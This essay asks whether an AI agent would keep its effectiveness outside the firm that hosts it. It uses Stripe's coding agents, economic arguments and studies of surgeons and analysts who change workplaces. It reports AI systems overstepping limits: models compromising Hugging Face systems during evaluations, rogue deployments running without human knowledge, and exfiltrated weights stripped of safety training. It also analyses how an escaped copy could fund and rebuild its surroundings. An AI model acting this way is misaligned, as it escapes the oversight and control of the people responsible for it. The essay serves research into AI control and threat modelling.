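# Would an AI agent stay effective outside the firm it works in?

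## What surrounds an AI agent inside a firm

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. Firms use agents for many kinds of office work, especially programming. At Stripe, a payments company, agents were producing more than a thousand code changes a week by March 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), and human engineers reviewed all of them.

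An AI agent working inside a firm relies on the firm's software, documents, accounts, computers and staff. People disagree about how well it would work without them and how long it would take to find substitutes. Some think these resources give the agent most of its power, so it would be weak without them. Others think a capable model, or people working with it, could rebuild them elsewhere fairly easily.

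The core of an AI agent is a file containing the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that a language model alone runs no continuing loop and so is not yet an agent. It needs software that gives it tools, manages its memory and keeps the loop going. This software is called the scaffold, though many engineers now say "harness". The setting includes the scaffold and everything else the firm supplies around the weights, including data, permissions, computing power and people.

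### One repair, from request to review

Suppose a company charges customers twice when they change their subscription mid-month. *Minions*, a two-part account by a Stripe engineer, describes the company's real coding agents in enough detail to trace how one would fix this hypothetical bug from start to finish.

The work starts when an engineer reads the complaints in a chat thread and tags the agent, which gives it access to the thread and any links in it. She is an operator, someone who sets an agent's tasks, corrects it, approves its steps or acts for it. Her message may be one line long, but she has already decided that the double charge is a fault and that it deserves attention now.

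The agent needs specialised processors to run the weights and an ordinary computer to make the repair. At Stripe, the ordinary computer is a "devbox", a cloud machine rented from Amazon that is ready within 10 seconds with a recent copy of the company's code. Stripe's human engineers use the same machines. The weights can be somewhere else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends its requests over the network to a server that runs the model. A firm that reaches a model this way never holds the weights.

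The model's weights provide general skills, such as reading code, forming a hypothesis about why the second charge occurs, and writing a correction. They provide much less knowledge of the particular firm. Stripe's code runs to hundreds of millions of lines, mostly in an uncommon combination of programming tools, and it uses a vast number of libraries that Stripe wrote for itself, which are therefore unfamiliar to language models.

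The scaffold turns the model's general skill into work by running a loop. It first assembles a prompt from the engineer's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. In Bolin's account, the model returns either a finished message or a request for a tool call, such as a search for the function that issues charges. That request is only text. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that the model proposes an action, and the scaffold has to check it, execute it and report the result. So the scaffold runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The next output might be a request to open a file, then to edit it, then to run a test. The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool call.

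Every pass makes the prompt longer, but a model can only handle so much text in one call. It handles text as tokens, which are short chunks that software converts into numbers, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens a call can use, counting both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls could exhaust it. Codex deals with this by compaction, which replaces the conversation history with a shorter list that represents it once the conversation passes a threshold. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a scaffold that checks for overflow after collecting tool results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes context management in its definition of a scaffold, on the grounds that every multi-step task accumulates observations, tool outputs and test results that take up the same limited space.

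Nothing in the loop changes the weights. Whatever the agent finds out about the double charge exists only in the prompt or in notes that the scaffold saves, and is lost when they are. The firm also cannot give the agent everything it has, because hundreds of millions of lines of code will not fit in the context window, so something must select what to include.

At Stripe, the selection draws on several stores of data and know-how (knowledge of how a firm's work is done, much of it never written down). Rule files in the code directories list the practices that apply there. Most load only when an agent enters the directory, because rules for the whole codebase would fill the context window before any work began. A central server offers nearly 500 tools for Stripe's internal systems and the outside services it uses. Agents can use these tools to look up documentation, support tickets and the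 state of recent builds, although each agent receives only a small subset. Stripe also has more than three million tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as intended. Together they form a record of what Stripe's engineers have learned about how payments should work. A billing team's unwritten know-how might include which old customers have unusual contracts and who understands the tax rules.

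Permissions are the accounts, credentials and access rights that let an agent read or change a system. Stripe's agents can run commands on a devbox without asking anyone, but according to the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, the devbox has no access to real user data or live services and no unrestricted route to the internet. In the billing case, then, the agent can rewrite the code that issues charges, but it cannot refund a customer. Gertler and colleagues distinguish a sandbox, which is a technical boundary around what a program can reach, from a permission policy, which determines which actions inside that boundary need approval. The two can fail independently. A program can destroy files it should have left alone without leaving its sandbox, and approval rules cannot stop a program that has escaped.

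Finally, the work goes back to people. When the agent submits its correction, the relevant tests run. If some fail, the agent gets one more attempt, and after the second run the branch returns to the engineer. Another engineer must review the change before it enters the codebase. Stripe reports more than 1,300 merged changes a week with no human-written code in them. That figure shows agents doing substantial work, but it counts only successes, and in each case people posed the problem and accepted the answer. It does not include attempts that engineers abandoned or finished by hand.

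### Dependence, replaceability and the retained share

An agent depends heavily on some parts of this setting that are still cheap to replace. Dependence is how much performance falls when a part is removed, and replaceability is how quickly and cheaply someone can obtain or rebuild that part elsewhere.

The agent cannot repair anything without a devbox, the computer it works on. But Stripe's devboxes run on machines that Amazon rents to the public, and Stripe calls the devboxes "cattle, not pets", meaning that they are interchangeable. The scaffold is similar. The same model can score several times higher in one scaffold than in another, but Stripe built its own by adapting goose, a coding agent from the company Block, and OpenAI publishes the code of Codex.

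Stripe's tests are harder to replace. They fit Stripe's systems, and engineers built them up over years. Someone who used the same model on different code would have to find or write different tests. The tools are partly replaceable. Stripe connects them through the Model Context Protocol, a public standard that anyone can adopt, but the internal systems they connect to remain Stripe's. A part can also be specific to the firm but matter little. For example, Stripe's engineers follow an agent's decisions on an internal web page. An outsider would not have this page, but its absence alone would not make any repair worse.

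The parts also overlap. Tests and a reviewer may each catch a bad correction if the other is removed, so an experiment that removed one at a time could show two small losses but miss the large one from removing both. The model is also not entirely separate from its setting. As Gertler and colleagues note, developers train models with particular scaffolds. Some of the fit between model and scaffold is therefore in the weights and would move with them.

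A single number can express what is left after all these losses:

retained share = performance outside the setting ÷ performance inside it, on comparable tasks

An agent might solve 60 of 100 tasks inside a firm and 24 of 100 comparable tasks on its first day outside. Its retained share would then be 24/60, or 40%. Over the next month, the agent or whoever is running it might find computers, assemble a new scaffold and collect reference material. If it then solved 54 of 100, its retained share would rise to 54/60, or 90%. Rebuilding would have recovered 30 of the 36 tasks lost in the move.

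People on both sides can accept the 40%, since even someone who thinks the setting is easily rebuilt can agree that the agent does worse without it on the first day. They disagree about the second figure. If the agent's power does come from its setting, a month of rebuilding might raise the total only from 24 to 27, for a retained share of 45%, and further months might add little. Removing an agent's tools and measuring the drop the same afternoon therefore cannot settle the disagreement, however large the drop.

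The 90% figure can also be misleading. If the agent solved 54 tasks outside only by using ten times as much computing power per task, it kept 90% of its success rate but lost much of its efficiency. If the firm improved its own setting during that month, so that the same model now solves 72 tasks inside, 54 outside is 75%. The inside figure may also include the operators' work, if they quietly corrected some of the 60 solutions before anyone counted them.

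The hardest part of applying the definition is probably deciding which tasks are "comparable". An agent that has left a payments firm has no payments system to fix, and the tasks that would matter to it outside, such as paying for its own computers, may never have come up inside. A retained share of 90% on coding problems therefore supports a claim only about coding problems. And because the retained share is a ratio, a very capable agent that keeps 40% of its performance may still outperform a weak one that keeps nearly all of it.

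### Three ways for control to fail

How much of the setting an agent loses depends on how the firm loses control of it.

The model's weights could end up on computers the firm does not control. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post from an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control, describes a model that leaves the data centre, runs on other hardware and is trained further to remove its safety training. The model leaves behind the firm's computing power, permissions and operators, and any account it has at the firm works only until the firm closes it. It also leaves behind the scaffold and the data unless copies travel with the weights, which is possible because scaffold code and internal documents are files too. The weights can leave only from a place that holds them, which means an AI developer, a host that runs the model for others, or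 a firm that runs it on its own machines.

An agent might instead stay on the firm's computers but escape the firm's direction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses the term rogue deployment for "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time, though not highly robust ones. Such agents have no operators who knowingly set their tasks, answer their questions or approve their changes. They may keep the computers, the scaffold, the data and the accounts for as long as nobody notices. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that a rogue deployment inside the company can be substantially worse than stolen weights, because it may have far more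 computing power and can interfere with the company's important work. However, it depends on computers and accounts that the firm can shut off.

The agent can also act on other organisations' systems while still running on the firm's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI then stopped evaluation runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. An agent in this position keeps its computing power and its scaffold, but the firm's documents and accounts may be of little use on the outside system, and nobody there is working with it. Because everything it runs on is still inside the firm, the firm can stop it if it finds out in time.

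These cases can overlap, because an agent that gains control of outside computers also has somewhere a copy of its weights could run. How far the problem then spreads depends on how hard the agent's setting is to replace, which is the second figure in the invented example. A loss of control that begins in one firm may stay there if the setting is hard to replace, since copies that get out will keep working badly. If the setting is easy to replace, the problem may stay confined only until someone or something rebuilds it.

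## The case that the surroundings are the source of its power

The arguments that an agent would be weak outside its firm are older than language models. Economists and philosophers first made them about people, factories and markets, and researchers later measured a similar effect in surgeons and stock analysts.

### Knowledge that stays with people and places

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning of the economy. Its supporters assumed that well-chosen experts could gather the relevant facts and work out the best use of a country's resources. Hayek allowed that experts might be able to gather scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. But he thought people were forgetting "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a manager may know that a machine is standing half idle,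 or that a warehouse has spare stock to cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers makes a living from such knowledge.

Knowledge like this is hard to gather in one place. Each person holds a fragment, the fragments often contradict one another, and some are useful only for a moment. Hayek argued that statistics don't solve this problem because compiling them means grouping things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the person on the spot has to make many of the decisions.

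A language model is in some ways like Hayek's body of experts, with strong general knowledge but little knowledge of the state of any one firm this week. In the billing repair, a model that understands accounting very well still couldn't tell that one old customer's contract permits the second charge unless a document or a colleague supplied that fact. Hayek's argument suggests that such facts are numerous, keep changing, and matter about as much as technical skill. As evidence of their importance, he cited the ordinary business experience that two managers with the same equipment can have very different costs.

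The later part of the essay supports this view less. When tin becomes scarce, its users see a higher price and use less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Because prices let people act sensibly while knowing very little, an outsider with money can buy many things without the knowledge that went into making them. Someone running a copied model could rent processors this way. But prices only cover things that are for sale, and nobody sells a billing team's memory of its unusual contracts.

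People could often write down the scattered knowledge Hayek described if anyone asked. But the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we can recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes how cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall. Most cyclists could not state this rule, and knowing it would not teach a beginner to ride.

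In the same book, Polanyi describes seeing a machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary that failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an exact counterpart worked well in Germany. The Hungarians lacked whatever the German workers knew about running it. Someone who copied a model's weights might be in a similar position.

Polanyi's argument needs some adjusting to fit a language model, because the model's own skills are tacit too. Nobody can tell from the weights how it writes a good correction, yet copying the weights copies the whole skill. The tacit knowledge that would stay behind belongs to the people around the agent. For example, a reviewer may sense that a change to the tax code is risky before she can say why, and the agent benefits from that knowledge only through her.

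### Chollet's essay, premise by premise

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, applied similar thinking to AI in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better successor, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long defended that idea, quotes the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

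Chollet starts from the premise that intelligence is always part of a broader system, so it makes no sense to imagine a "brain in jar" whose intelligence could grow without limit. He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that every real intelligence is specialised. A human brain placed in an octopus's body, for example, might not last more than a few days. The theorem is weak support because, as Yudkowsky replies, the real world is far more orderly than the average of all possible problems. The octopus example is better because it describes a capable mind that fails after losing the body it developed with. An agent trained with one scaffold may have a mild version of the same problem when moved to another.

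Chollet's next premise concerns upbringing. He points to children who grew up in the wild and who, he writes, could not acquire language or human behaviour when they came back to civilisation. This has little bearing on an agent that leaves a firm. The agent is more like an adult who emigrates, because its model has already had its upbringing, in the form of an enormous quantity of human writing, and the results are in its weights.

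Chollet then argues that exceptional intelligence does not bring exceptional power over one's circumstances. He points out that people with very high IQs are not solving the world's major problems or taking control of the world, as they would be if it did. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. He concludes that the environment is the bottleneck. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory, agrees that intelligence alone has rarely explained why some individuals changed history. His example is William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But Barak adds that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large enough and ran fast enough. Anyone with the processors can run many copies of a model, so a lone genius may be the wrong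 comparison.

Chollet argues that human intelligence is mostly outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and the internet, and that each brain is a module in a much larger system. On this view, improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. If he is right, much of what looks like an agent's ability is really the ability of the system around it.

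Chollet's last premise is that when one part of a system improves, the other parts hold it back. He thinks this is why science has advanced at a roughly steady pace despite ever better tools, while Barak thinks progress has been accelerating. Even if Chollet is wrong about science, the bottleneck argument is useful for thinking about an agent trying to rebuild its surroundings. Someone could download a scaffold in a minute but still wait weeks for an account that requires a verified human identity, and that wait would determine how long the whole recovery took.

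The external intelligence Chollet describes belongs to civilisation as a whole, so an agent that leaves its firm still has the textbooks, the public internet and most of the world's published software. His essay supports the claim that an agent depends on its firm only if much of the useful external intelligence is private, held in the firm's records and its employees' heads. Hayek and Polanyi give reasons to expect that some of it is, but none of the three says how much.

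### Hanson on projects that work alone

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson discussed a case closer to that of a single firm in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a small project could build an AI that improved itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, and Hanson disagreed.

Hanson expressed his doubts by asking whether an investor should fund a hypothetical company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that can each help improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use them to make still better tools, and emerge only when it can more or less take over the world. Hanson thought that such bursts of mutual improvement do occur but nearly always run out quickly. The closest real example he discussed was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which built computer tools in the 1960s, including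 the mouse, partly so that his team could work better on the next tools. The laboratory produced famous inventions but never came close to outpacing the rest of the computer industry.

Hanson argues that a modern project makes very little of what it uses. Its computers, materials and methods come from thousands of other firms, each of which keeps improving its own small part. A project that cuts itself off loses those improvements, while rivals that trade and share still get them. To win, it would have to improve faster alone than everyone else does together. During the debate, Hanson also reposted an older essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, which criticises visions of the future in which a space colony or an intelligent machine supplies nearly all its own needs.

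This argument applies fairly well to an agent that has lost its firm. The agent would have to obtain for itself the supplies that the firm's purchasing department, engineers and data teams used to provide. But Hanson was arguing about who would win a race against the whole world, and an agent could do serious damage without winning. He was also arguing about isolation, and a rogue copy with money could buy what it needed, so it would not be isolated in his sense. His argument therefore applies fully only if the copy has trouble trading.

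Developments since 2008 have also changed what a small project can start with. Language models are trained on the writing of a vast number of people, which is roughly what Hanson would have expected, since he thought a capable AI would need a great deal of accumulated content. But the trained model's weights fit in a file, and whoever has them benefits from all that earlier work without having to trade for it again.

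### Surgeons at more than one hospital

Unlike these writers, Huckman and Pisano (2006) measured how much a skilled worker loses by changing surroundings. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* studies heart surgeons who operate at several hospitals in the same period. Most studies of this question follow people who change jobs, so they must separate the effect of the move from the effects of age and experience. A surgeon who operates at two hospitals in the same three months has the same skill and training at both.

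The figures here come from the working-paper version, Huckman and Pisano (2003), *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*. It covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations, in which a surgeon uses a piece of vein or artery to route blood around a blockage. In 1994 and 1995, 203 surgeons performed them at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. The surgeons were mostly independent contractors, while the nurses, technicians and other team members usually worked for one hospital. So a surgeon who went to another hospital left behind the team, the equipment and the routines.

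Huckman and Pisano judged performance by how many patients died in hospital, after allowing for how ill they were. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

log-odds of death = a + b × (the surgeon's cases at this hospital last quarter) + c × (the surgeon's cases at other hospitals last quarter) + controls

The controls included each patient's condition and, in some versions, the recent records of the surgeon and the hospital. If practice at one hospital were just as useful at another, b (the effect of a surgeon's cases at the same hospital) and c (the effect of cases elsewhere) would be equal. But b was −0.0111, while c was −0.0007 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A surgeon with about 18 more cases at a hospital in the previous quarter had a predicted death rate there 0.34 percentage points lower, against an average of 1.8%. Ten more cases elsewhere changed the predicted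 rate by 0.01 points.

The published abstract, as quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009), reports preliminary evidence that the surgeon's familiarity with the hospital's assets may explain the result. Another possible explanation is that a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business might have the influence to get its best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano added the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass cases to the equation, the effect of local practice shrank but remained clear. The difference between local and outside practice was then significant only at the 13% level, so the data do not separate the two explanations well. Patients may also go where a surgeon already does well. Using the previous quarter's cases reduces that problem but does not remove it.

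Huckman and Pisano calculated how much the death rate among a surgeon's patients would fall if he moved every operation to his main hospital. From a typical 3%, it would fall by 0.32 percentage points for a surgeon who had been splitting cases 60/40, but by only 0.08 for one who already did 90% of his operations there. Across Pennsylvania, ending the splitting would have prevented about 12 of roughly 600 deaths a year, on the simplifying assumption that surgeons and hospitals were otherwise equally good.

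The size of this loss depends on how it is measured. Suppose a surgeon with an average 32 recent cases at one hospital starts operating at another where he has none. Taken literally, b implies that his patients' odds of dying would be about 40% higher, which raises the death rate from 1.8% to around 2.5%. That difference would matter a great deal to patients, but the surgeon's retained share, measured by survival, would still be above 99%. An agent's retained share could mislead in the same way on tasks where it usually succeeds but its rare failures are serious.

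### Star analysts who change banks

The surgeons kept working at hospitals they knew, but *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) studied people who left their firms. They were stock analysts whom clients had ranked among the best in their industries. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), an earlier article from the same research programme, describes the data, which cover 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked analysts every year by polling money managers on qualities such as the accuracy of their earnings estimates, their knowledge of the industry and their written reports.

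Analysts are a good test because little except the firm changes when they move. Most stayed in the New York area, covered the same companies, and wrote for the same clients. Of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street, 85% believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

Groysberg and colleagues found that 46% of the analysts who changed firms did poorly in the following year. Performance, as measured by analyst rankings, fell by about 20% on average and had not returned to its old level five years later. The analysts therefore kept around 80% of their earlier performance, if a ranking can be treated as a quantity that falls by a percentage.

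Results differed widely by kind of move. Performance fell most among analysts who went to weaker banks and those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years, then did as well as those who had never left. *Can They Take It With Them?* reports no significant fall, in the short or long term, among those who went to better banks or took other team members with them.

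Interviews give some idea of why. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have obtained in under an hour, and then found that the new bank didn't have the industry data needed for a spreadsheet. At Sanford C. Bernstein, salespeople passed analysts' recommendations to clients and reported the clients' reactions. An analyst who moved to a better bank got more of this support, and one who brought a team kept part of it. Many new colleagues also resented the star's pay and withheld information or refused to cooperate.

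Women were another exception, according to American Banker's *How Women Succeed on Wall Street*. They tended to stay successful after a move whether or not a team came with them. Groysberg suspected that some were more talented, since they had probably had to work harder to become stars. In *How Star Women Build Portable Skills* (2008), he also explained that many had built their work on relationships with clients and the companies they covered, and these relationships survived a change of employer.

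The rankings measure more than skill. Money managers vote for analysts who have been helpful to them, and a bank with a large sales force can make an analyst more visible. Some of the fall in rankings may therefore reflect lost publicity rather than worse analysis. Analysts were also not assigned to banks at random. A strong bank may hire only people it expects to do well, which would make moves to stronger banks look safer than they are.

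Even at face value, the pattern supports only half of the view. Performance clearly depended on the setting, and the losses were largest where the new setting was poor. But an equally good bank was an adequate replacement after two years, and a better one was adequate immediately. Most of these analysts depended on having a capable bank around them, and several banks could fill that role.

### Where an AI agent differs from a surgeon or an analyst

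Surgeons and analysts keep their skills when they change surroundings, but they perform worse. A copied model also keeps all its learned skill, so in this respect it has little advantage over a person. If the human studies are any guide, complete weights alone do not protect an agent from a large loss of effectiveness.

An agent may lose more of its experience than a human would on leaving a firm. An analyst who has spent ten years at a bank remembers which clients care about which numbers, and some of that remains useful at the next bank. If only the agent's weights were copied, the copy would lack its experience of the firm, which is usually stored in prompts and saved notes. If the firm had trained the model further on its own records, the weights would contain more of this experience, but much of it would be useless elsewhere, like a surgeon's knowledge of where a particular hospital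 keeps its instruments.

The agent's clearest advantage over the analysts is that its colleagues may be easier to replace. Analysts who moved with teammates had no significant fall in performance, but persuading a whole team to resign together is difficult. If an agent's colleagues were copies of the same model, anyone with the weights and enough processors could start more of them. Agents that mainly check one another's work would therefore depend less on their firm than agents that rely on human reviewers. Copies could fill the role of a junior analyst or a second programmer, but not that of a salesperson whom a client has trusted for fifteen years.

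An agent also loses its accounts when it leaves a firm, as an employee does, but a person usually has an easier time afterwards. Every analyst in the study had a new employer who wanted them and supplied an office, data and staff. Every surgeon moved to another working operating theatre, so the studies measure moves between equipped workplaces. A rogue copy of a model might arrive on a rented server with no employer, legal identity or data, and its losses could be far larger than 20%. The analysts' moves would be a closer match if a criminal group or a government had stolen the weights and prepared a place for them.

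The two years that the analysts needed is probably the figure that applies least to AI agents. Part of the delay came from resentful colleagues and from successful people being slow to give up old habits, and neither should affect a copied model much. An agent can also read all of a new firm's documentation far faster than a person can. But some knowledge of a workplace comes only from being there when the quarterly accounts close or a supplier fails, and reading faster doesn't make those events happen sooner.

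Little of this applies to a rogue deployment on the firm's own computers, which keeps most of its surroundings. The prediction of a large loss in effectiveness is about agents or weights that leave the firm.

### What the view predicts

On this view, an agent that leaves its firm should immediately get much worse at its work. The decline should be far larger on tasks that depend on the firm's private facts than on tasks that don't, such as self-contained programming problems. It should be largest for an agent that arrives alone somewhere badly equipped. Recovery should be slow and expensive, because the agent or its new operators would have to collect scattered facts, earn people's trust and obtain access one account at a time. Copied documents would help at first but go out of date as the firm's systems and customers changed.

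The human studies give good reason to expect some loss of performance even when skill is intact, and a greater loss in poorer surroundings. They offer less support for the slow recovery that this case also predicts, because the analysts who moved to comparable banks did recover, and many of the obstacles they met were human ones. The prediction would be wrong if an agent outside its firm, with public software and rented computers, regained most of its performance within days on work similar to what it did inside.

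## The case that the surroundings can be rebuilt elsewhere

People who expect an agent to recover quickly can accept that it needs some surroundings to work in. They think a capable model would soon learn how a new place works, and that the skills in its weights are valuable enough to pay for replacing much of what it left behind.

### How much experience a new place requires

In the reply to Chollet that MIRI published, Yudkowsky says he knows of no major writer in the field who claims that a mind can solve problems independently of its environment. He also accepts that a general learner needs some experience before it is good at a particular problem, but he denies that it must need a lot. In answer to Chollet's octopus example, he asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use the new body. Chollet's argument shows that there must be some delay, but not whether it would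 last three days or three decades.

To explain what he means by general ability, Yudkowsky compares ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. Another follows Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with no idea of the bias and learns from the flips:

chance that the next flip is heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (all flips so far + 2)

A predictor that learns from each flip does slightly worse than one fixed at 73% heads when the coin matches that figure, but far better when the coin is very different. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, the fixed predictor is right from the start, while the learner begins at 50%, gets to about 71% after 12 typical flips, and is within half a point of the truth after 200. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the fixed predictor stays at 73%, while the learner reaches about 7.4% after 200 flips.

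An agent leaving a firm may be somewhere between the two. Yudkowsky also describes a learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. It first predicts a 73% chance of heads, but later flips can shift that. With the coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its prediction is still about 40% after 100 flips and 13% after 1,000. A model that a firm had trained heavily on its own methods might adapt slowly elsewhere for the same reason. Coin flips also take almost no effort and give a result at once, whereas an agent that waits a week to hear whether a client liked its work learns much more slowly.

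Yudkowsky uses the Moon as an example of ability that carries over. He argues that people can function there because it has enough in common with the Earth for reasoning from past experience to keep working. This is a good point about reasoning, but the astronauts also had a large staff on the radio and brought their own supplies, including air. Without those supplies they would have died within minutes, however well they could think.

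His evidence that learning can be fast is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Unlike an earlier version, it started without any human games, and after three days it was far better than any person. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under four chess masters. If one strong player can beat a crowd, an agent that loses many colleagues may lose less than their number suggests. But Kasparov could see the whole board, while a firm's employees each know things that the others don't.

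*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares a similar game-playing program, AlphaZero, with self-driving cars. Both improve through repeated practice. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars have taken more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and developers could expand practice only cautiously. An agent working outside its firm would probably learn some tasks quickly and others slowly. It could practise programming against automatic tests thousands of times a day, but it could not practise winning a supplier's trust that way.

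The two sides also disagree about bottlenecks. Chollet thought that the slowest part of a system holds back the rest. Yudkowsky answered that smart agents often find ways around bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. His answer works well for anything with a substitute, such as processors, which an agent may be able to rent from another company if the first won't supply them. It doesn't work as well for the firm's own customer records, because no other company has them.

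### What the weights are worth

An escaped model would need money even if it learned quickly. Xu and Shulman (2021) argue in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that such a model would be much richer than it looked. Mark Xu wrote the post from interviews with Carl Shulman and published it on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

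The post begins by questioning a story in which a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AGI called Alice. A copy of Alice escapes onto the internet and eventually takes over the world, because it avoids the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make an AI do what people want. But Alpha would start with 100 to a million times as many resources as the copy. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An escaped copy with a millionth of that budget would have had less than $10,000 for the same three months.

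Xu and Shulman compare the copy to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of its money. They say the employee would need 13 years to catch up even if their money grew twice as fast as the fund's. The 13-year figure is right only if the employee's money doubles relative to the fund's every year. A reader called Hoagy pointed out that if the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, catching up would take nearly two centuries.

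But the post argues that money is the wrong thing to compare. A hedge fund is valuable because it can outperform the market, partly by using secret trading strategies. An employee who knows those strategies might be carrying closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%, or $100 billion instead of $100 million. Similarly, much of Alpha's future income depends on Alice's weights, and the escaped copy has all of them.

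Xu and Shulman estimate what the weights would be worth to Beta, an imagined rival company that wants to sell the same kind of model. They assume that a monopoly would be worth one to three times what Alice cost to train, that competition would halve the profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. Their estimate is between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion. The lower figure follows from their assumptions (a trillion dollars × ½ × 10%), but the upper one should be $750 billion (three trillion × ½ × 50%).

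Even that may be too high. In a comment, Ben Pace noted that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price nears the cost of production, so a second seller might destroy much more than half the profit. Xu replied that he was unsure how this would work out. A model can also benefit its developer in ways a thief cannot copy. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, which examines the finances of GPT-5, points out that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and help a company raise money for the next one.

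Xu and Shulman give another reason to expect the weights to be very valuable. They quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who reasons that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then spending half as much six months earlier on one that could merely transform it was almost certainly worthwhile. The earlier investor would have had six months of extraordinary profits. If investors see this coming, they will bid up the price of researchers and processors until a powerful model earns perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. The market for such models would then be a large part of the world economy before any of them was powerful enough to take over, and a stolen copy would be proportionally valuable. If investors are less far-sighted, the copy's value is harder to predict.

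The retained share depends more on the buyer than on the exact price. Beta might already have processors and customers, and the post suggests that it could also have robots, chip factories and people to supervise the model. A copy that reached Beta would then have working surroundings already in place, like the stock analysts who moved to an equally good bank. But Beta would also have the weights and could run them under its own direction. Alice would have little left to bargain with, so a copy that was effective in a new firm might not stay rogue for long.

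### Two traders and a billion-dollar strategy

A dispute between two trading firms offers a rough test of the hedge-fund comparison. In early 2024, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood left Jane Street for Millennium Management, a hedge fund. Jane Street sued in April, accusing them of taking an "immensely valuable" strategy for trading options in India. Options are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell something at a set price. According to Claims Journal (2024), the strategy earned Jane Street $1 billion in 2023.

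That is at least 7% of the firm's net trading revenue for 2023, which Claims Journal reports was less than the $14.2 billion it made in the first nine months of 2024. If the two traders really did take the strategy with them, their knowledge was worth roughly the share of the firm that Xu and Shulman had guessed.

They appear to have earned far less with it at first than Jane Street had. In Bloomberg News' *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), Schadewald said the pair had made about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. At its 2023 pace, the strategy would have made Jane Street about $200 million in ten weeks, so they were earning about 2% as much. One possible reason, Schadewald said, was that Millennium limited how much his team could lose in a day, while Jane Street took "an extreme amount of risk". Traders with the same knowledge will usually make less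 if their firm lets them risk less money.

The 2% is a very crude figure. Schadewald had a legal interest in making the number small. Jane Street, which had an interest in showing a large loss, claimed that its profits from the strategy had fallen by half in March because a competitor was using it. The defence later said that Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the traders left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). The two sides settled in December without disclosing terms, so no court decided whose account was right. A few weeks at a new firm are also weak evidence of how the traders would do after a year.

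Jane Street and the traders never agreed on what the traders had taken. Jane Street called it a secret strategy, while the traders said they were using their own experience, some of which Schadewald had gained earlier at Barclays. The distinction matters less for a model, because a copy of its weights contains whatever it learned in training, secret or skill. An agent running on those weights would still need permission to risk someone else's money.

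### Earning a living and staying online

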